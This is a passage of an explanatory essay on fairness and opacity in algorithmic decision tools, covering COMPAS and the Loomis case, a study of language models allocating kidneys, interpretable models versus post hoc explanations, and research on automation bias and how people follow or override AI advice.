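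Hellman thinks the usual debate compares two different things. Equal precision helps a judge know what to believe about a defendant, whereas fairness is mostly about what the judge does, which depends on the consequences of mistakes. She imagines an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Whether it is unfair to men depends on whether the errors give them lower or higher grades than they deserve, not on unequal accuracy alone.

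Hellman therefore recommends comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In the Broward County data, the false positive rate is 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and 0.5 times for White defendants. This difference does not prove that somebody decided wrongly flagging a Black defendant mattered less, because the same ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, where the program used one threshold for everybody. Hellman treats the difference only as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice. She and Hedden disagree less than it first appears, since both regard unequal error rates as possible evidence of unfairness rather than unfairness itself.

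She prefers to remedy the problem with a more accurate tool, even if the developer has to use race to build it. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for White defendants than for Black defendants, and a model without race cannot account for that difference. She argues that American law restricts this use of race less than many developers assume.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the claim, often made in defense of calibration, that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups at once, and a tool can be calibrated for some of those groups and not for others. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all of them. COMPAS, for example, was roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with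 high scores. A judge who knew only that the tool was calibrated by race would overestimate the risk posed by a woman with a high score. COMPAS's developer sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* makes a different objection, based on hiring. People do not normally consider a lack of calibration in hiring to be unfair bias, and it is hard to see why algorithms should be held to another standard. If the same standard applies, developers should be open to adjusting a tool's output afterwards to counteract unequal false positive rates. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a possible compromise, a weaker version of calibration called Spanning, which keeps some of calibration's attractive properties and is compatible with equal error rates in some nontrivial cases.

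The coin example is a good reason for auditors not to treat a gap in error rates as proof of discrimination. But it only addresses whether a prediction is fair, and a court also has to decide what to do with the prediction. More than a third of the Black defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk were not arrested again. Whether it was right to hold them in jail depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which calibration does not measure.

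Developers who aim only for accuracy in effect choose calibration, the measure Northpointe defended, over equal error rates, even if they never consider fairness measures. In *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt show that in many settings, training without a fairness constraint produces scores that are calibrated by group. As the scores get closer to the best possible, they violate other standard criteria, including equal error rates, more strongly.

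### Language models and the kidney

A language model may have no threshold to inspect. If someone asks a chatbot which of two patients should get a kidney, the answer puts one consideration ahead of another, but no setting records how much weight each consideration had. A researcher has to work out the model's priorities by asking it about many cases.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) did this with nine models and compared their answers with choices people had made in earlier studies. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. All date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may have different leanings.

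In the simplest cases, the two patients differed only in age, drinking or number of dependants. Like most people, the models generally chose the younger patient and the lighter drinker. Their choices were less predictable for dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku more often chose patients with fewer of them.

People and models differed more when one consideration had to outweigh another. A second test used eight types of patient, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The 289 human participants tended to put age ahead of drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. People also made exceptions, and might choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, whatever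 the patients' age or health. A fixed priority amounts to giving one consideration infinite weight, which few people would do if they had to write the weights down.

A third set of cases came from a study designed to find choices that divide people. When one patient was better on every measure, over 90% of people usually agreed on the choice, and the models agreed with them. In the contested cases, most models often favoured the patient most people had rejected. The models gave more weight to expected years of life gained and to how many hours the patient would work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to how long the patient had been waiting.

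The models also rarely avoided choosing between the patients. When Dickerson and colleagues repeated the first test with the option of flipping a coin, people used it across nearly all the scenarios, but most models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, though still much less than people. Changing the option to "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. Even without a coin option, people's answers varied more than the models' did. People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% for each model.

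These results don't show that the people were right, since their choices may reflect, for example, a prejudice against drinkers, and a majority can be morally wrong. Consistency also has advantages, because a patient's chances should not depend on which doctor is on duty. But when a hundred doctors disagree, a patient can ask for a second opinion, and the disagreement is a warning that the case is difficult. If a hundred hospitals consult the same model, they may all get the same confident answer, with no sign that many people would have chosen the other patient. However, the study used stylised dilemmas, while real kidney allocation also involves medical compatibility and regulation. It also did not test whether doctors would follow the models' advice.

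Further training can change these defaults. The team trained four smaller open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people, then tested them on other choices by the same people. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, went from predicting 58% of the choices correctly to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. When the training data included coin flips, the models learned to flip coins too, but over 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

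This kind of training makes the trade-off more deliberate, but someone still has to choose whose judgments to copy. The human data in the study came mainly from Western, educated and relatively rich populations, and patients elsewhere might set different priorities.

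## What opacity hides, and from whom

A system is opaque to a person who cannot find out why it gave the advice it gave. Dickerson's team had to infer from the kidney models' choices how much weight the models gave to age or drinking, because nobody could look it up. Opacity depends on the person as well as the system, since an engineer may understand a score that baffles the judge who reads it.

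### Three reasons why someone can't find out

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) separates three sources of opacity: a company or state may keep the system secret, a person may lack the technical knowledge to read it, or the model may be too complex for anyone to follow. The table shows who can usually find out why a system gave its advice when only one of these sources is present.

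| Source | Decision subject | Person reading the advice | Outside auditor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | No | Usually not | Only with access from the owner or a court | Yes |
| Lack of technical knowledge | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Complexity of the model | No | No | In part | In part |

Secrecy most harms a person's ability to contest a decision. Claimants know their own circumstances best, but when the model is secret, they can't point out what it gets wrong about them. Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding errors that the developer missed or would rather not disclose.

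A claimant who lacks technical knowledge may have the full documentation and still be unable to use it. An expert could help, so the ability to contest a decision depends partly on whether the claimant can afford to hire an expert. The official has a problem too, because they must justify a refusal they can't explain.

A complex model can be opaque even to the people who built it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that someone with the skill to understand a model may still be unable to, because it has too many connections and weights to inspect. Developers can still find errors by testing the model, but they often can't tell why it made a particular one.

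Sheer volume can have a similar effect on regulators. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which adapts Burrell's scheme to government oversight, gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, where more than 1,250 devices exceed the capacity for review. Publishing more documents wouldn't help, because the agency can't read the ones it already has.

The remedies differ too. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that building explanations into a system can address both complexity and lack of technical knowledge, but that secrecy is harder to solve and people may not always want to solve it. A benefit office that published exactly what triggers a check would help fraudsters avoid one, but it could still let an independent auditor see the triggers.

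### Secrecy in a sentencing hearing

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and operating a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the risk tool that ProPublica examined in Florida, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record in ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

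Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the accuracy of the scores because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. The state's supreme court rejected his appeal. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Bradley (2016) reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers in it, such as how many times the police had arrested him (12).

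A defendant who can check the information behind his COMPAS score can catch a typing error, but he still won't know how much 12 arrests add to the score or whether they should add that much. In *State v. Loomis*, the two sides couldn't agree on how COMPAS used sex. Loomis argued that it treated sex as a factor in criminality, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court held that using sex was acceptable either way because it made the scores more accurate.

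The judges also knew little about how COMPAS worked. An expert witness testified that the sentencing court didn't know which population COMPAS had compared Loomis with. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a concurring opinion that her colleagues had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Her colleagues had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief, which she thought was a mistake because "the court needed all the help it could get."

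The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports must also carry written warnings, including that Northpointe has kept the weights secret, that some studies suggest the tool may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk, and that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin. A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score may be wrong but not in which direction or by how much, so it is hard to see how the judge could correct for the error.

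The sentence stood partly because the trial judge later said he would have imposed it without COMPAS, which had only reinforced his assessment. But Bradley also notes that COMPAS scores are based largely on criminal history, which the judge had already taken into account. Some of that reinforcement therefore came from counting the same record twice, and a judge can't tell how much without seeing how COMPAS weights its inputs.

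The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the Wisconsin court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. Loomis complained that he had no way to find out whether his score was wrong, and nothing in the case shows that it was.

### A patient who asks what went wrong

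Hospitals in Britain's National Health Service have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell the patient the known facts and apologise after a serious safety incident. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* that an opaque system can leave doctors unable to explain themselves properly.

They illustrate this with an invented case. A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department tired, unwell and slightly confused. A triage model rates her as low-risk for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so staff see other patients first. Hours later she goes into septic shock. A review finds that the model relied heavily on a fast heart rate as a sign of sepsis, and that the beta blockers she takes had kept her heart rate down. But the doctors can't work out why the model discounted her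 confusion, and the company that sold it won't disclose how it works.

Doctors are often unsure why a patient got worse, and the duty of candour doesn't require certainty. Ibrahim and Hudson distinguish this ordinary uncertainty, where staff can still examine how they reached the decision, from opacity designed into the system. In their view, a meaningful explanation would include the main clinical features behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the model's reliability for similar patients. They don't expect doctors to decode a neural network.

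A hospital could arguably meet the letter of the law by telling the woman that its software rated her as low-risk and that nobody knows why. Ibrahim and Hudson make the stronger ethical claim that patients are entitled to intelligible reasons for decisions that affect their welfare. The model's complexity may not be what prevents the hospital from giving her those reasons. If the company let the hospital rerun her record with a faster heart rate, and then with the confusion removed, staff could learn a good deal about what went wrong without understanding the model's internal workings.

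### Explaining a black box or building a clear one

Developers can respond to complexity in two ways. They can build an interpretable model, which is restricted to a form people can follow directly, such as a few rules or a short points table. Or they can keep the complex model and afterwards use a separate method to produce a simpler account of its behaviour, called a post hoc explanation.

SHAP, a widely used post hoc method, divides a score among the inputs. Suppose a benefit office's model scores claims as follows.

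| New address | New bank account | Fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 10% |
| Yes | Yes | 50% |

SHAP explains a score of 50% by starting from the 10% baseline, adding the inputs one at a time, and averaging each input's effect over every possible order. The new address adds nothing if it comes first and 40 points if it comes second, so its average contribution is 20 points. The same is true of the new bank account, so the official sees "new address +20, new bank account +20".

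The arithmetic is right, but the official could easily conclude that a new address is suspicious by itself, when a new address alone leaves the score at 10%. A claimant who proved that the address wasn't new might expect the score to fall by 20 points, but it would fall by all 40. If the developer had written the model as a rule, "raise the score to 50% if both are new", nobody would need a separate explanation.

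Rudin (2018) makes the general case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A post hoc explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, the developer could use the explanation instead. It must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person reading it usually can't tell which.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while using different inputs. Rudin's example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, which included a simple statistical model of the scores that used race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so such a model might fit the scores well even if COMPAS itself uses only age and criminal history. "You scored high because you are Black" could then be a good summary of the pattern and a false account of the calculation. (The unequal error rates that ProPublica reported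 don't depend on this point.)

Explanations of image models often leave out too much to be useful. A common type highlights the parts of a picture that the model relied on. Rudin gives the example of a husky photograph in which the areas highlighted as supporting "Siberian husky" look essentially the same as those supporting "transverse flute".

Complicated models also make clerical errors more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). With a short rule, a defendant could check both the answers and the result.

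Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests. She reports that a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from understanding the results well enough to correct the data. She suspects that black boxes remain in use more for commercial reasons than for accuracy, since it is difficult to charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

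Rudin's argument is convincing for risk scores in courts and benefit offices, where the data are mostly of this kind. It is weaker for scans and free text. She accepts that complex models have a large advantage with images, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into those models. Nobody has found a short list of rules that can do what a chatbot does. A rule that everybody can read may still be unjust. Three rules based on past crimes would penalise people from heavily policed neighbourhoods, although this would be easier to see than in a complex model.

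### Do explanations help people catch errors?

If explanations work as a safeguard, people who see them should reject more bad advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 non-professionals who had experience buying or assessing used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The team chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw a short explanation written by the model.

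| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode the advice when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

In one experiment, explanations made people more likely to follow good advice but didn't measurably change how often they caught bad advice. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction on how often they caught it. The change in the odds of overriding a wrong answer could plausibly have been anywhere from a 31% fall to a 20% rise.

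Overall accuracy still rose by about three percentage points. The groups were right between 61.8% and 66.9% of the time, whereas someone who followed every piece of advice would have scored 75%. Participants therefore got more answers right by following the advice more often, without judging any better. If the advice had been worse than their own guesses, the same push to follow it would have made them less accurate.

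The team also tested another kind of transparency by showing participants separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, people who could see them caught 25.0% of the errors, compared with 37.5% for people who couldn't. Agreement didn't indicate whether the advice was right, and both verdicts came from the same model. Loomis's judge was in a similar position when he was reassured by a score that drew on the record he had already read.

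The result for explanations fits earlier work. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that some explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by it. Participants had to find the way out of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations helped when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the proposed exit much easier than solving the maze unaided. They helped less when they took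 a lot of effort to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one paid more.

These experiments suggest that an explanation helps when the reader can check it against the case. Anyone can see whether a suggested path runs through a wall. A paragraph arguing that a car is overpriced gives the reader the model's reasons but no new evidence about the car. An official could check "the declared rent is twice what the landlord reported" by looking up a document, but could do little with "unusual pattern of circumstances: +20".

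The wider evidence is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Interventions of all kinds, including explanations, had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six, with some studies possibly counted in more than one category. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so their results are a poor guide to how an experienced judge or doctor would use an explanation.

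### Are people any easier to see into?

Critics of opaque systems may be asking for a level of transparency that they never get from people. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that this is a double standard. A judge can say that an offence was serious and the defendant's record was bad, but nobody can inspect how the judge weighed the two, and the judge may not know either. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) similarly observes that human minds are often opaque to each other and sometimes to themselves. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that we should ask algorithms for the sort of reasons we accept from people, such as aims and considerations, rather than details of their inner workings.

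One reply is that we can question people. Ibrahim and Hudson point out that a doctor can testify about what they did and reflect on it, even if imperfectly. United Nations University's *Rational opacity governing intelligence beyond understanding* accepts that institutions were opaque long before AI, but argues that a biased algorithm making millions of decisions a day is much harder to challenge than a flawed human judgment, which people can question and appeal.

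This reply overstates what testimony can reveal. An official who distrusts market traders will probably not say so at an appeal, and may sincerely believe that he refused the claim because of the paperwork. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. An auditor can examine the data and the target that the developer chose, then change one detail of an application and run it again. The auditor cannot run the same test on a judge, who would have to sentence the same defendant once as a Black man and once as a White man, with no memory of the first hearing.

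Kleinberg and colleagues make this conditional on rules that require developers to keep the necessary records and let auditors see them. Loomis had no such access, so their argument is a strong case against secrecy but a much weaker defence of the system that scored him. Complexity need not stop researchers who do get access. Obermeyer's team found the racial bias in the hospital algorithm without following every step of its calculations. But an audit like that describes thousands of patients as a group, and doesn't show why any one of them missed out on a place.

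London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, asks whether patients need to know how an opaque system reaches its results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and it still isn't certain why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this patchy, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and verify that it is accurate. On this view, respect for patients would be a poor reason to withhold an opaque sepsis alarm that saved more lives.

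Ibrahim and Hudson take the point seriously but answer that medicine also depends on accountability and trust. They would require more explanation as the risk rises, so a model that predicts missed appointments could stay opaque but a triage model could not. This doesn't fully resolve the problem, because greater accuracy also saves the most lives in high-risk settings.

London's argument is better limited to cases where someone can verify the model's accuracy. A hospital can find out which patients developed sepsis, and it could run a trial of the alarm as it would of a drug. A court that checks a risk score against later arrests has no such independent test. Opacity is therefore easier to accept in the hospital than in the court, even if the two models are equally complex.

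### What decision subjects are owed

In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that using an opaque model may wrong the people it scores, even if the model is accurate and auditors have found no unfairness between groups. In their view, decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which cover both how they form beliefs about a person and how they act on those beliefs. An official who refuses a loan or parole because of an opaque score may not know which facts about the applicant affected the score, and so can't judge whether those facts were good reasons for a refusal.

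This differs from a right to an explanation because the failure occurs while the official is deciding, even if the applicant never asks for reasons. It also offers an answer to the double-standard objection, because the duty applies whether or not the official uses a computer. An official who refuses a claim on a hunch also fails to give it proper consideration.

Grant, Behrends and Basl treat the breach as a weighty reason against using opaque systems, so other reasons could still outweigh it. A patient with suspected sepsis would probably care more that an alarm is accurate than that the doctor fully understands it. Loomis had a stronger claim that the judge should understand the grounds for the decision, because the state was deciding whether to lock him up.

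A judge can consider a score properly without understanding every weight in the formula. According to Rudin, COMPAS doesn't take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and many judges may not know this. A judge who assumes the score includes it may take too little account of the crime, or may misread a low score for someone who has just done something terrible. Northpointe could explain this in one sentence on the report without revealing its formula.

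## How people follow and override advice

A judge who knows what a risk score leaves out still has to decide how much weight to give the score. People can make mistakes by following bad advice or rejecting good advice, and they may make either mistake more often in decisions about one group than another. Lawmakers usually rely on a human reviewer to catch a system's mistakes, which works only if the reviewer can tell good advice from bad.

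### How automation bias works

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it for errors. Researchers first described it in aviation, and they distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the person does nothing because the system gives no warning. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice from the system despite evidence against it.

Suppose an official in the example benefit office notices a forged rent receipt in a claim that the model didn't flag. If she lets it go because she assumes the model would have caught anything serious, she makes an omission error. If the model flags an honest claim and she rejects the claim despite a landlord's letter supporting the claimant, she makes a commission error.

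Advice also changes what people look for. When a case is flagged, an official who might otherwise have read the whole file before forming a view starts from a suspicion, looks for a discrepancy that would explain it and stops when she finds one. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that people who defer to automated systems scrutinise cases less independently. They also pay more attention to whatever the algorithm emphasises, often without realising it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk relative to other considerations, so a score can influence a judge who does not simply adopt it.

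A good track record probably makes this worse, because checking seems like a waste of time after a long run of correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that built trust this way. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

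| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The tool in the experiment was wrong 30% of the time, and a clinic would presumably not keep such a tool, so the experiment is a poor guide to how many patients would be harmed in practice. Rarer errors could be harder to catch, though, because people would have even less reason to look for them.

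### Planted errors and trained doctors

In a randomised trial, Ihsan Qazi's team tested whether training protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, NEJM AI). The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual resources. Half the doctors could see the original recommendations, and the other half could see versions in which the team had planted errors in three of the six cases.

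Three physicians, who didn't know which group a doctor was in, graded the diagnoses, the evidence and the proposed next steps. Doctors given the original recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the altered ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Doctors in the altered group put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the original group.

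These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of a planted error. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, a 14-point fall overall means a fall of about 28 points on the altered ones. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger still.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source may mislead doctors. A wrong diagnosis from a trusted colleague might lead them astray just as often, and the trial can't rule that out because all of its advice came from ChatGPT. Adding a third group of doctors, who would get the same wrong recommendations word for word but believe that a human colleague had written them, would settle the question. If they did as badly as the ChatGPT group, the cause would be the wrong information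 and not the machine. That would change the remedy, since a label saying "AI can make mistakes" would do little for doctors who believe any confidently worded advice.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc made a similar comparison outside medicine in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In three experiments in the Netherlands, the third with civil servants, participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. This supports the objection, although it doesn't show that people check either kind of advice well.

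Qazi's trial also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy below the unaided level. The effect was less clear in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its answer made the same mistake in 56.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% for doctors who couldn't see it, and the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Some cases mislead both doctors and software, so counting every shared error as automation bias would exaggerate the bias.

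Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried to reduce the problem with a nudge, a small change in how the advice appears on screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings averaged the judgments of three other language models. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

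This result is encouraging, but the true gain could be anything from trivial to very large, and the trial can't show which part of the nudge helped. The traffic light may also work better against planted errors than real ones. Other models can probably spot a mistake that a researcher inserted, but they are more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, in which case the light would be green.

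### Mistakes added and mistakes removed

Studies that plant errors in a system's advice show how bad advice does harm. To find out whether the advice does more harm than good overall, researchers also have to count the mistakes it corrects.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI prediction. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the team counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of that threshold. In 560 aided assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, 38 times from right to wrong and 29 times from wrong to right.

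On this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had its help. Without a time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Both results can hold because an expert who moves from 60% to 50%, when the truth is 45%, becomes more accurate without crossing the line. One who moves from 26% to 24%, when the truth is 30%, becomes only slightly less accurate but ends up on the wrong side of it. For a patient whose treatment depends on the DNA test, the side of the line an estimate falls on matters more than the average error. Nobody in the study repeated the task unaided, so some of the 67 switches may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same image.

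*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* had clinicians diagnose ear images before and after seeing an AI's answer. In 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI had disagreed with the clinician's correct answer in only 13 of those 46 cases, so wrong advice can explain new mistakes in at most 1% of the assessments. In the other 33, the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis and the clinician changed it anyway.

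Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the quality of the advice. Ear clinicians who gave up their own diagnosis for the AI's were right 95.9% of the time. The pathology model was highly accurate on only about half the images, partly because Rosbach's team wanted realistic errors. Whether a doctor's willingness to be persuaded is useful or dangerous depends on the quality of the advice, and doctors often can't tell how good their hospital's system is.

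There is less evidence from working clinics. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers primary care in Africa, where evaluators judged 115 of the model's responses, or 7.8%, to contain potentially harmful recommendations. Clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of these fully and 42 partly, and they didn't act on the other 48 (about 42%).

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* is more reassuring. It compared the clinical notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot with those of doctors who didn't, and a classifier could hardly tell them apart. This test would have detected wholesale copying, but it might have missed a handful of wrong suggestions that doctors accepted.

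### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is more accurate than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, became less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. People seem to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's.

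The ear clinicians also made mistakes when they rejected the AI's advice. They were wrong in 71 of the 104 cases where they did so, though the AI may have been wrong in some of those 71 too. The professors rejected contradictory advice most often, about a third of the time, but were right in only 11 of their 26 rejections.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which a language model had raised a red alert about what the clinician had recorded. The panel rated 91.8% of the model's responses as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions clinically unjustified. Some clinicians may have had good reasons they didn't record, such as a patient who couldn't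 afford the drug, but that is unlikely to explain so many of these decisions.

People may use advice poorly partly because they get too much of it. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people who received algorithmic advice every time responded to it weakly and often failed to notice when it was especially useful. Those who received it only when the system expected it to improve on their own first prediction responded to it more and made more accurate predictions. A hospital could copy this by raising fewer alerts. But staff who get fewer alerts are more likely to assume that nothing is wrong when there is no alert, which is how omission errors happen.

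### How an even-handed score produces unequal decisions

Selective adherence means following advice when it matches one's prior beliefs about a person or group and overriding it when it doesn't. An example was the official who distrusted market traders but received an even-handed list.

Suppose that the 400 honest claimants whom the benefit office's model flags are 200 shopkeepers and 200 market traders, from equally large groups. The model treats the two groups alike, but the reviewers believe shopkeepers and distrust traders. They clear 90% of the honest shopkeepers and only 40% of the honest traders, so the office wrongly refuses 20 shopkeepers and 120 traders.

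The same thing can happen even if no reviewer is prejudiced. Suppose instead that the flagged claimants live in two towns. North has 180 of the shopkeepers and 20 of the traders, and South has the reverse. Reviewers in North are careful and clear 90% of honest claimants, while those in South are overworked and clear 40%. Within each town, the rate is the same for shopkeepers and traders.

| | Honest claimants flagged | Wrongly refused by prejudiced reviewers | Wrongly refused when the towns differ |
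|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeepers | 200 | 20 | 30 |
| Market traders | 200 | 120 | 110 |

An auditor who looked only at the final decisions would find nearly the same gap in both cases, but retraining reviewers to ignore a claimant's trade would help only in the first.

In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright studied a 2011 Kentucky law that made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges could override the default, and they did so more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar White defendants. Judges in whiter counties also changed their decisions more in response to the law. As a result, a law meant to make bail more lenient benefited White defendants more.

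Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that when Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing, defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason is that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who tend to have high scores because youth predicts reoffending. Courts have long regarded youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less blameworthy. A risk score does not measure blame, and a researcher who measures only reoffending would count this leniency as a mistake.

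A judge may override a risk score out of prejudice or on principle, and override rates alone can't show which. It helps to ask whether the judge could state the reason openly and apply it to everyone. Being more lenient with defendants under 21 passes that test, whether or not one agrees with the policy, but distrusting the score when the defendant is Black fails it.

The experimental evidence on selective adherence is mixed. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched group stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Their third experiment, with civil servants, didn't reproduce this. It took place shortly after a Dutch scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test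 it. Another possible explanation is that the earlier result doesn't apply to civil servants.

### Is a human reviewer a safeguard?

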